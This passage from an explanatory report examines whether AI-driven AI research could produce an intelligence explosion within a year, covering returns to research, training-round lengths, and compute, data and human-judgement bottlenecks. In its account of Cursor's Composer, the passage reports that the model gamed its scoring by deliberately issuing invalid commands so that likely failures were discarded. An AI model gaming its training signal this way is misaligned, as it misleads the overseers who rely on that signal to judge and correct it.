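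Chan and colleagues point out that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. If so, improvements in ability would add more to the research workforce than the model assumes, and the real r would be higher than the estimates.

Growth in computing power biases the estimates in the other direction. Companies used more and more chips throughout the period the estimates cover, and some software improvements, such as the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), help much only in very large training runs. An analysis that credits researchers with all of the transformer's benefit will overestimate r for a future in which the number of chips stays fixed.

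This effect could be large. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites a study in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older network designs with and without individual innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of only about 2.6.

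Most estimates also measure training efficiency, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently they run. The two have sometimes improved at similar rates. In image recognition, for example, Forethought cites doubling times of 16 months for training efficiency and 15 months for running efficiency. Nobody has shown that returns to research are the same for both in current language models.

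Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested these equations on growth of a few percent a year, so applying them to the much faster growth of an intelligence explosion means extrapolating well beyond that range. The equations also imply that infinite labour would produce infinite progress in finite time. That can't happen, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and chips can only run so fast.

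Even if r is above 1 when AI takes over the research, it can't stay there forever, because a fixed stock of chips can support only so much capability. At that limit, r would have to fall to zero. Eth and Davidson, like Sotala, doubt that the limit is low. They add that the first systems able to do all AI research will probably take far more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests that learning could become much more efficient.

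They also argue that an explosion is more likely if capable systems arrive early, because people will have used up fewer of the available improvements by then. The length of interval (a), the time until a capable system arrives, could therefore affect the two intervals after it.

### Doing more tasks and doing them more cheaply

Using a single r means treating research labour as one quantity, so that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, finds this implausible. It would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

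Tadepalli therefore divides AI research into many tasks and tracks two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of the tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. Better work on a task that AI can already do counts as efficiency, though people would ordinarily call it an improvement in capability.

The tasks in this model complement each other, so extra work on one only partly makes up for too little work on another. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one task can substitute for another. When σ is zero, the scarcest task limits progress and extra work on the others adds nothing. Tadepalli uses 0.61, which he takes from an economic model of AI automation because nobody has measured σ for AI research.

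If efficiency improves without limit but AI never learns any new tasks, the tasks that only people can do cap research output. Economists call this a Baumol effect. If AI can do half of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour makes research output only about six times as large as people could achieve alone. If it can do 90% of them, the maximum is about 370 times.

Now suppose AI keeps learning new tasks but never gets more efficient. The company has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks. New abilities help it use its labour well but don't increase the supply, so its total research output can never exceed the human and AI labour it started with.

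An explosion therefore needs both kinds of progress to be fast enough. The condition is

r_E = λη/β > 1 and r_C = λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

where λ and β mean the same as before. When AI technology improves by 1%, the amount of AI labour from each chip rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. The smaller of the two returns determines whether progress eventually accelerates, so a high value of one can't make up for a low value of the other. Full automation isn't necessary, as long as the human share shrinks quickly enough.

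Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns, r_E, at 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. He divides the logarithm of yearly growth in efficiency, about 2.5-fold, by the logarithm of yearly growth in staff at leading laboratories, about 2.4-fold. He estimates capability returns, r_C, at 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

Tadepalli's capability estimate starts from METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI systems complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. Since 2023 this length has doubled about every 131 days, and he attributes 46% of the growth to software. He then estimates how research work divides between short and long tasks, and concludes that each doubling of task length lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

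This last figure comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours, none of which took people more than 18.5 hours. The estimate becomes much less favourable when Tadepalli also includes tasks of one to four hours. Capability returns would still be about 1.4 if nothing else changed, so his conclusion that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is fairly robust.

He also ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible values for each input. Both conditions held in 49% of them, although he warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80%.

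An r of 1.07 would barely sustain acceleration. At that value, the ten doublings in the worked example above would take about 16 months. The comparison is rough, since that example assumes AI does all the research, while in Tadepalli's model people always do some of it.

### What would have to be measured

In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

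The best available measure is how much the computation needed to reach a fixed test score falls each year. Tadepalli relies most on an estimate that uses prices for openly available models on a test of graduate-level science questions. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, it implies a 3.2-fold improvement a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. On its own, this would put efficiency returns at about 1.4. Using only the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues found don't depend on scale would put them at about 0.1. Tadepalli averages these two figures with estimates from language model training and image recognition, so his result of 1.07 depends partly on how much weight he gives each source.

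The growth of research effort is uncertain too. Research and engineering staff across the sector have grown by about 23% a year, much more slowly than staff at the leading laboratories. Using that figure would raise the estimate of efficiency returns to about 4.4. The leading laboratories' own growth rate seems more relevant to their progress, but they also benefit from ideas that others publish.

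Companies could supply much better data, since they know what their newest models cost to run and how many people work on them. Chan and colleagues also want them to report how they divide research spending between staff, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers. This breakdown matters especially for Tadepalli's model, which counts the computing power that runs AI researchers but not the computing power they need for experiments.

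Companies have been adding researchers and chips at the same time, so even better records wouldn't fully separate their effects. Ho and Whitfill therefore propose experiments. One would randomly assign computing budgets to research teams and compare their progress. Others would test how much of the apparent progress in software comes from better data and whether improvements found in small experiments still work in large ones.

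## How long one round of improvement takes

The equations behind returns to research treat progress as continuous, so any gain in the software speeds up research immediately. They leave out the time needed to train and test a successor. If that takes a laboratory four months, the old system does the research for those four months, however large the next gain turns out to be.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls the length of a round the generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear reactions. Fermi's reactor shows why it matters, because its output would have doubled far faster at the same k if all the neutrons had emerged immediately.

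### Exponential growth and two faster kinds

Ord starts with the smooth version:

dA/dt = k × A^p

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, A is the system's capability and k is a constant. The exponent p, which Ord writes as r, equals 1 + λ − β in the equation that Chan and colleagues use, so p is above 1 exactly when returns to research are above 1. If p is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If p is above 1, capability reaches infinity at a finite date. For example, if p is 2, A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year, then A reaches 2 after six months, 10 after about 10.8 months and 100 after about 11.9 months, and becomes infinite at 12 months.

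Ord calls this singular growth, and he isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. The formula could still describe a long stretch of progress before some limit applies.

Between these two kinds lies growth that is faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date. To find it, Ord replaces A^p with a general function f(A) and adds up the time that each small gain takes. The whole climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity takes

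t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

This total is finite if f(A) is A² but infinite if f(A) is A × log(A), although growth in the second case still overtakes every exponential. The second case could arise if A counts AI researchers and each contributes a little more as the community grows. Only a narrow range of functions behaves this way in the smooth equations, and Ord would have treated it as a minor point, but it becomes the normal case once improvements arrive in rounds.

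### Why infinity needs shrinking rounds

With rounds, the equation becomes

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

where Aₙ is capability after n rounds. If f(A) is A² and A starts at 1, capability goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806. The smooth version with the same function reached infinity within a year, but here every number in the sequence is finite. To get to infinity by some date, a system would have to complete infinitely many rounds before it.

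Suppose every round takes four months, and the first three multiply capability by 2, 4 and 8. After a year the system is 64 times as capable. If the pattern continues, it is about two million times as capable after two years and 35 trillion times after three. This growth is extremely fast, but it isn't a singularity, because capability never becomes infinite in a finite time.

The doubling time would give the wrong impression here. Ord calculates it by dividing the length of a round, Tₙ, by the number of doublings the round contains:

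Dₙ = Tₙ / log₂(Aₙ / Aₙ₋₁)

Each round in this example takes four months, but the doubling time falls from four months to two, then to 1.3, and keeps falling towards zero.

Suppose the first round takes four months and each later round takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many rounds would then fit into eight months. Even if every round adds the same fixed amount, capability passes every finite level before the eight months are over. In Yudkowsky's example, engineers who run on the chips they design make infinite progress in a finite time for the same reason. Ord traces a version of that example to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985.

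Ord's general result is that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two things are true:

- The lengths of all the rounds, T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …, add up to a finite time.
- The gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

He calls the condition on time the Zeno condition, and no gain, however large, can make up for failing it. Suppose the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Capability still doesn't become infinite in a finite time, because the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is finite, and a gain of only 1/n per round is enough for capability to become infinite within it.

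Both of Ord's conditions concern the entire future course of the process, so the few years of returns measured so far can't show that they hold. For example, if a system's monthly growth rate rises from 10% to 20% and then 30%, growth is faster than exponential, but it won't reach infinity in a finite time if that pattern continues.

An infinite value may also mean little, depending on the measure. If a system stops making mistakes, its average time between mistakes becomes infinite, but its reliability has only risen to 100%. Ord warns that METR's measure of task length behaves somewhat like this, so it could become infinite while a system still lacked important abilities.

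### What a shortest possible round would do

Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds can become arbitrarily short. If rounds stop getting shorter and each one multiplies capability by the same factor, growth becomes exponential. He therefore expects progress in an intelligence explosion to start at the human pace, accelerate while automation shortens the rounds, continue at a fast but steady rate once they stop shrinking, and then level off near some ceiling.

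For the one-year question, the shortest possible length of a round matters more than whether growth could be infinite in principle. In the table's example, the first round lasts four months, and each later round takes half as long as the one before until it reaches that minimum. Every round doubles capability.

| Shortest possible round | Rounds completed in a year | Gain after a year |
|---|---|---|
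| 4 months | 3 | 8-fold |
| 2 months | 5 | 32-fold |
| 1 month | 8 | 256-fold |
| Half a month | 13 | 8,192-fold |
| A quarter of a month | 22 | about 4 million-fold |

None of these processes has a singularity, yet their gains differ by a factor of about 500,000. Over a fixed period, larger gains can make up for longer rounds. For example, the process with four-month rounds and gains of 2, 4 and 8 produces more improvement than the one whose rounds shrink to two months.

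The table's weakest assumption is that a one-week round achieves as much as a four-month round. Whether a one-week round could achieve that much depends on what laboratories do during a round.

### What fills a round

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the steps from an idea to a better model. Researchers design an improvement, write tests to judge it, and build the software to try it at scale. They then look for bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and add the ideas that worked to a core training run. A failure at any step can delay the whole round.

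OpenAI also sorts its agents' work into six phases from Epoch AI's list of research tasks: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Epoch made the list because the standard American catalogue of occupations describes research too vaguely to track its automation.

Laboratories publish few durations for these steps, so outsiders try to estimate them. In *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines*, for example, Shankar (2026) asks models about dated events to infer when their training data ends, but he warns that everything in his analysis is an estimate. Ord suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and reinforcement learning.

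Small experiments take hours or days. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* records 153 attempts by 18 AI models to speed up the training of a small language model. The best attempt, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, closed 82% of the gap to the human record in just under nine days. About half of that progress came in the first 24 hours.

The long training run for a leading model takes about three months, according to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which put the gap between releases of such models at one to two years. That gap has probably shortened since. OpenAI has published results for 13 models covering about four years, or roughly one every four months, although some may have been in training at the same time.

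Reinforcement learning, testing and release can be much faster when the changes are small. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours for the coding model at Cursor, which makes software for programmers. In each cycle, the company collects users' reactions to the current version, trains the model on them, tests the new version for signs that it has become worse, and releases it. In comparisons on real users, this training made the model's edits 2.3% more likely to stay in the code and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.1%.

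Composer's updates show how quickly a company can train, test and release a new version, but they aren't recursive self-improvement because Composer doesn't design its own successor. People still had to watch the process, because Composer learned to exploit the scoring. The training system originally discarded examples in which Composer gave an invalid command, so Composer began giving invalid commands on purpose when it was likely to fail.

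### Slow rounds and fast ones

These durations are for different kinds of round. Ord's own examples range from decades for a new generation of chip-making machines, through months for better pre-training, to seconds for a change in scaffolding. Further training of an existing model falls in between. Cursor built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, a pre-trained model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It made Composer 2.5 better at long tasks through harder practice problems and new training methods. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* dates Composer 2 to March 2026, about two months before Composer 2.5.

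Ord doubts that a laboratory could make all its progress through fast rounds, without waiting for three-month training runs, because each fast round changes only a small part of what makes a system good at research. An agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffolding may improve for a while, but its gains will probably be limited if the model inside stays the same. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, similarly argues that most other methods in the field harness intelligence that comes from pre-training.

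There is some evidence that later training can contribute a lot. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability. The first models trained to reason at length before answering appeared in September 2024, and since then the leading score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such training. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which both set records on the index, came out four months apart. Better pre-training may account for part of this rise, so the evidence doesn't refute Pachocki, but fast rounds clearly do more than make small improvements to a finished model.

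Slow rounds have meanwhile become more productive. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) find in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the logarithm of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell by about 0.022 a year for OpenAI's pre-trained models from 2022 to early 2026. It has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. This rate, like a doubling time, depends on both the gain per round and the length of the round, so the rounds may not have become any shorter.

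### Which steps could shrink

AI can shorten the steps that involve thinking and writing. At OpenAI, attendance fell in 2026 at the office hours that teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. But if a six-month round consists of three months of design and three months of training, making the design instant would still leave a three-month round.

Training can become shorter too, although it has been getting longer. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models grew about 1.4-fold a year from 2020, as developers used more computing power to train each model. It also calculated that runs longer than about nine months waste resources, because a developer who waits can start with better algorithms and chips.

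A simple version of that calculation shows that faster progress would shorten the best length. Suppose algorithms and chips together become g times as good each year, and a run of L years has to end on a fixed date. A longer run does more computing but starts with older technology, so its value is proportional to L × g^(−L), which is highest when L = 1/ln(g). Epoch estimates that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and chips 1.35-fold, which makes g about 4 and the best length 8.6 months. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, tripling about every five weeks, the best length would fall to about one month.

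Reinforcement learning can slow a round down because feedback on a long task arrives only when the task is finished. Composer's users usually react within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect later agents to work in the background for several hours before anyone looks at the result, so this part of a round could get longer as agents improve. Testing on long tasks also has to wait for them to finish, and safety reviews and pauses can add weeks.

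### How much retraining would slow an explosion

Forethought estimated how much training time would delay an intelligence explosion. Its median assumption is that software efficiency has to double about five times before research becomes twice as fast. For a whole round of improvement to become twice as fast, training also has to take half as long. A developer can achieve this by using one doubling of training efficiency to train an equally capable model in half the time, rather than to train a more capable one. The pace of progress then doubles after six software doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes only about 20% longer.

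That result assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. Forethought also modelled a sudden start, in which AI takes over all the research while a training run still takes 100 days. Half the computing goes to finding better algorithms and half to continually training the system. If the pace of research doubles after every three software doublings, the model's capability goes to infinity after 16 months, or after ten months if the initial training run takes 30 days. Without retraining, it would take five months.

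Infinity is only a convenient endpoint here, and Forethought describes the work as a rough research note. Still, the one-year deadline falls between ten months and 16, so whether it is realistic could depend on how much companies have shortened their training runs before AI takes over the research.

### Whether continuous updates do away with rounds

Cursor's five-hour update cycle suggests a reply to Ord. If updates arrive continually, it is hard to tell where one round ends and the next begins, so the smooth equations may be right after all. Forethought's model with continual training has no separate rounds, and it does reach infinity.

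Ord considers a smooth version that keeps the delay:

dA/dt at time t = f(A at time t − T)

The pace of progress at any time depends on the system as it was T months earlier. If T is always four months, progress over the next four months depends entirely on systems that already exist. Their capability is finite, so they can produce only a finite gain. The same is true of each four-month period after that, so capability never reaches infinity. Capability can reach infinity in Forethought's model because better algorithms begin to improve the system without any minimum delay.

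The time between a model's release and the release of the first successor it helped develop from the start can also be longer than the time between releases. Suppose a company starts a new project every two months and each takes eight months. It releases a model every two months, but the first successor that today's model can help develop from the start will come out at least eight months from now. Ord's T corresponds to those eight months.

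So his result still holds with continuous updating, as long as there is some minimum delay between an improvement and its effect on research. It matters much less in practice when the delay is short. With five-hour rounds, an average gain of only half a percent per round would double capability every month, and over a year the smooth equations would be a good approximation. But the gains would have to continue for thousands of rounds, and the attempts Prime Intellect recorded slowed within days.

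If automation made research ten times as fast and never accelerated it further, each year would still bring ten years of progress at the human pace. Ord doesn't conclude that a process without a singularity would be manageable.

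## Computing power, data and human judgement as limits on speed

Research needs several inputs and AI makes only some of them plentiful, so high returns to research and short rounds don't guarantee a fast loop. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to test ten ideas a week. If a million AI researchers replace its hundred human ones, it will have far more ideas to choose from and should choose better ones, but it can still test only ten a week. How much its research speeds up depends on how well extra thinking can make up for the shortage of chips.

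### How a scarce input caps the pace

Tadepalli used the elasticity of substitution, σ, for how well one research task can make up for another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to thinking and computing power:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is the effective research effort, L is the thinking that people or AI systems supply, and K is the computing power for experiments. The weight γ (gamma) measures how much experiments count relative to thinking.

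To find the cap, set K and L to 1 at the start, so that F is 1 too. Then hold K fixed and let L grow without limit. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks to nothing and F approaches γ^(1/ρ). With equal weights, that is

cap = 2^(σ/(1 − σ))

The table is based on the assumption that the pace of progress is proportional to F. An elasticity of 0.5 makes the exponent 1, so unlimited thinking can at most double the pace. An elasticity of 0.8 makes the exponent 4, which raises the limit to 16 times the pace.

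| Elasticity (σ) | Speed-up from 10 times the thinking | From 1,000 times | From unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no cap |

Economists have estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and equipment in other industries. According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), their estimates imply that AI research could reach at most between about 2 and 100 times its starting pace. One estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7, which would put the cap at about five times.

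Once research reaches the cap, progress also starts to slow, because ideas keep getting harder to find while effort can no longer grow. Suppose software efficiency doubles every nine months, and unlimited thinking then makes research 16 times as fast, so that the next doubling takes about 17 days. If returns to research, r, are 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78 times as much work as the last. Efficiency would then double about five times in the first year, but ten doublings would take 19 years.

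Scarce chips also make it harder for progress to accelerate. If experiments and thinking have equal weight, a 1% increase in thinking raises research effort by only about half a percent, so progress accelerates only if r is above 2, rather than above 1. When σ is below 1, that gain shrinks as thinking becomes more plentiful. Whitfill and Wu conclude that the growth rate can then rise without limit only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider this fairly implausible, since human researchers could then have caused an explosion by themselves.

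The caps in the table deserve less trust than the mechanism, because equal weights can be right for only one starting point. If equal weights applied to a laboratory with a single slow researcher, an elasticity of 0.5 would imply that adding colleagues could at most double that person's progress, and real laboratories have done better. The formula is also symmetric, so with the same elasticity, unlimited chips would at most double the pace of today's researchers.

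### Chips for experiments

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent their money between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If chips can easily do the work of researchers, the companies should have bought a lot more computing per researcher, and they did. This gives a σ of 2.58, which would mean there is no cap.

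However, a laboratory may need experiments close in size to its largest models, and those models kept growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the scarce input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford. The price of each experiment rose faster than wages. They estimated an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra thinking adds nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

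The data can't settle which version is right, partly because there are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly records of research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. This is a serious problem for the second version because it makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. By that estimate, experiments used nine times as much computing as final training runs, far more than the assumed third, although the two figures may be based on different categories of computing.

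Forethought gives several reasons why chips may limit AI research less than equipment limits a factory. The estimates for other industries come from cases where the ratio of labour to equipment changed about twofold, whereas automation could change it by a factor of thousands. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if every researcher were as good as a company's best instead of its median one. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because companies reorganise around whatever has become plentiful. Automated researchers might reorganise in days or weeks.

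Forethought also argues against treating K in the formula as fixed. When training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs then grow as the software improves, so the cap disappears and r again only has to be above 1.

This doesn't help if laboratories need experiments near the size of their largest training runs, because those runs would grow too. Forethought replies that algorithmic progress didn't slow down over the past ten years, even though the world's capacity for such experiments fell because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. That is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, but weaker evidence against 0.8, because the number of researchers was growing quickly and could have made up for some of the loss.

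Forethought's best guess is that σ lies between about 0.83 and 1. In that range, a shortage of chips would do little to slow progress until the amount of thinking has grown around 100,000-fold. It tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

A company's stock of chips wouldn't stay fixed for a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold annually, and in the formula, tripling K triples the cap. But companies would have had this growth without automation, and they can't suddenly speed it up. Local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. AI systems doing research also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used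 to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

### Algorithms that need a larger scale

Some improvements might not work without more chips. For example, a network design might make no difference in a small model but reduce the computing power needed for a training run a hundred times larger by 90%. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, too few for the larger run, would see no benefit in its tests, and it couldn't use the design even if a brilliant AI researcher worked it out on paper.

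Much of past progress seems to have been somewhat like this. In the retraining experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, changes whose benefit depends on scale accounted for nearly all of the gain in efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues show what this could mean with a deliberately extreme model:

C = min(A, T) × T

In this model, capability depends on the quality of the algorithms (A) and the amount of training computing (T). If T is 100 and A is 10, capability is 1,000. Raising A to 100 brings capability to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until T grows. Under these conditions, an AI system could keep making discoveries without making its successor any better.

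They also offer a more encouraging explanation of the same history. Companies were buying more chips each year, so they looked for algorithms that would work well in large training runs and had little reason to improve small ones. If the stock of chips stopped growing, researchers would look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories with few chips already do to some extent.

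It isn't clear how much progress research could make if it had to rely on small-scale improvements. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that pre-training algorithms have improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. At those rates, efficiency doubles about every 20 months at small scale and every nine months at the frontier, so research limited to small-scale improvements would start at less than half the usual pace. The small-scale rate may understate what such research could achieve, because it comes from a period when small-scale efficiency wasn't the main goal.

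### Whether the data exist

AI systems also need examples to learn from, and a July 2026 article in Transformer describes a disagreement about how long producing them would take. Tom Davidson of Forethought expects AI to get past this problem quickly. In mathematics and programming, a model can generate problems, keep the ones whose answers pass a check, and train on them. For other fields, he expects researchers to find algorithms that learn from far fewer examples. People show that this is possible, since a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, orders of magnitude less practice than Waymo's self-driving cars needed. A system that learned this efficiently could pick up a new field from a small amount of human data.

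Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher, thinks a lack of data will slow down AI research itself. Good AI research depends on choosing promising experiments, coordinating dozens of projects and running huge computing clusters. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads, so even an AI that learned more efficiently would have no data to learn it from. Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. He suspects that developers would need months of such recordings to begin, that their first attempt to use them would fail, and that many small delays like this would add several years to the process.

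People who produce training data see a similar problem. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice environments for AI companies. To train models to resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read, his company needs experts in attacking AI systems, and only a limited number are available to hire. He warns that rushing this work produces "slop".

AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and some guesses are that they use around 20% of their computing to generate data. Money can buy more recordings and experts' time, but it can't make a year-long project finish in a month, so it won't necessarily remove the delays Reed describes.

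How much a lack of data slows the loop depends on which abilities it affects. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from broad ones that are useful elsewhere, and the loop needs only the narrow ones. AI companies employ the relevant experts, and much of their research produces code and measurements that programs can check. A lack of data about law or factory work would therefore do little to stop AI from improving AI. It could still delay superintelligence, which has to exceed the best experts in those fields too. Reed's argument therefore seems stronger for the years between a self-sustaining loop and superintelligence than for the start of the loop.

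### Human judgement and eight times the code

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Their research didn't become eight times as fast, because researchers also have to decide what to try, interpret results and talk to each other. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculated how much a researcher's total output must have risen.

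He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. In the simplest model, total output is multiplied by M^β, where M is the factor by which the amount of code increases and β is the share of time that coding used to take. With eight times as much code, a researcher gets √8, or about 2.83, times as much done.

That model sets the elasticity between coding and other work to 1. Kwa then considered two worlds in which it is lower or higher:

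- **World (a):** Code is of little use without more judgement to go with it. As coding gets faster, researchers spend more of their time on other work, so AI must have made each hour of coding extremely productive for the total to rise eightfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, an hour of coding yields 23 times as much code, coding takes up 17% of researchers' time, and their total output is 2.75 times as high.
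- **World (b):** Code can replace most other work. With an elasticity of 3, researchers spend 95% of their time coding. An hour yields only 4.2 times as much code, and their total output is 3.07 times as high.

The answers are close by mathematical coincidence, because the elasticity has almost no effect on the result when code output rises by a factor near e² (about 7.4).

But these two worlds would develop very differently from here. In world (a), human judgement is the scarce input, so total output would be only four times its original level even if coding took no time. The formula caps the gain from unlimited code at a factor of 2, and researchers could double that by spending all their time on judgement. Output in world (b) has no such cap.

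Kwa's estimate depends on how useful the extra code is. AI might write more lines for the same function, and people might ask for programs they would not have written themselves. If AI speeds up important code much less than trivial code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. If the code is also 1.83 times as wordy, a rough figure from an earlier METR study, it falls to about 2. Kwa settles on about 2.5. His colleague Nate Rush considers these problems more serious and suspects that useful code has risen by only about 2.5 times, in which case the simple model gives 1.6.

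AI progress speeds up less than researchers do, because it also depends on computing power. Kwa uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of progress is proportional to researcher speed to the power 0.55 and computing power to the power 0.45. If researchers work 2.83 times as fast and computing power stays the same, progress is 1.77 times as fast. Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI had sped up the company's progress by well under a factor of two, and that the gains were mostly in engineering rather than research judgement.

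Anthropic gave a much higher code figure in a securities filing in October 2026. According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. The jump is so large that the two figures may not measure the same thing. The new figure is also far enough from e² that the elasticity matters in Kwa's model, which now gives a total output of 3.7 times the original if the elasticity is 0.5 and 12 times if it is 2.

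For the elasticity to be 0.5, AI would also need to have made each hour of coding about 550 times as productive. Either code and judgement substitute for each other more easily than that, or much of the new code is worth very little. Anthropic could help settle which is true by publishing how its researchers divide their time.

### The case that the loop is too weak

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps improve AI, and he expects progress to be very fast compared with almost any other technology. But he calculates that the feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, and stronger still to run away.

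His argument holds even if no single input runs out. Each further step in AI capability takes exponentially more chips, money and research effort, so better AI may be needed just to keep progress at its present rate. Someone who looked only at how much the models contribute could therefore expect an explosion even though the pace wasn't changing.

Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, also reports Naam's arguments that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process and that there was no sign yet of progress accelerating. In a later essay, Naam argued that large groups of AI agents are less effective than many people believe. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly argues that friction and repetition increase as a company applies more agents and computing power to a problem.

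In an experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Returns to spending on human researchers fell much more slowly. If agents mostly find the easy improvements, running more of them won't help much.

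Smith reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that research costs per unit of progress were rising and concluded that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find.

Naam's figure of five to ten comes with a chart based on a model by Cunningham and colleagues, who did a similar calculation. They measured capability with Epoch AI's index and found that acceleration sustains itself if each point makes research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers later reported in a survey that AI made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that gain is 9% a point, which is below the 15% threshold.

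Engineers probably overestimate how much AI helps them, and a laboratory's research also depends on chips. Kwa's overall speed-up of 1.77 would be only 3.6% per point, so the feedback would have to be about four times as strong. That is close to the lower end of Naam's range, which suggests he was roughly right about the average since early 2025.

The average is a less certain guide to the next year. By Kwa's account, code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025 and eight times the old level two quarters later, so the latest points on the index have probably added much more than the earlier ones. Newer evidence also counts against the claim that progress hasn't accelerated. OpenAI's pre-training has improved several times faster since early 2026, and Garicano and Imas agree that AI progress has sped up. In a METR note, two of the economists behind the 15% threshold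 write that the evidence for any single bottleneck isn't overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

### What a doubling of the pace rules out

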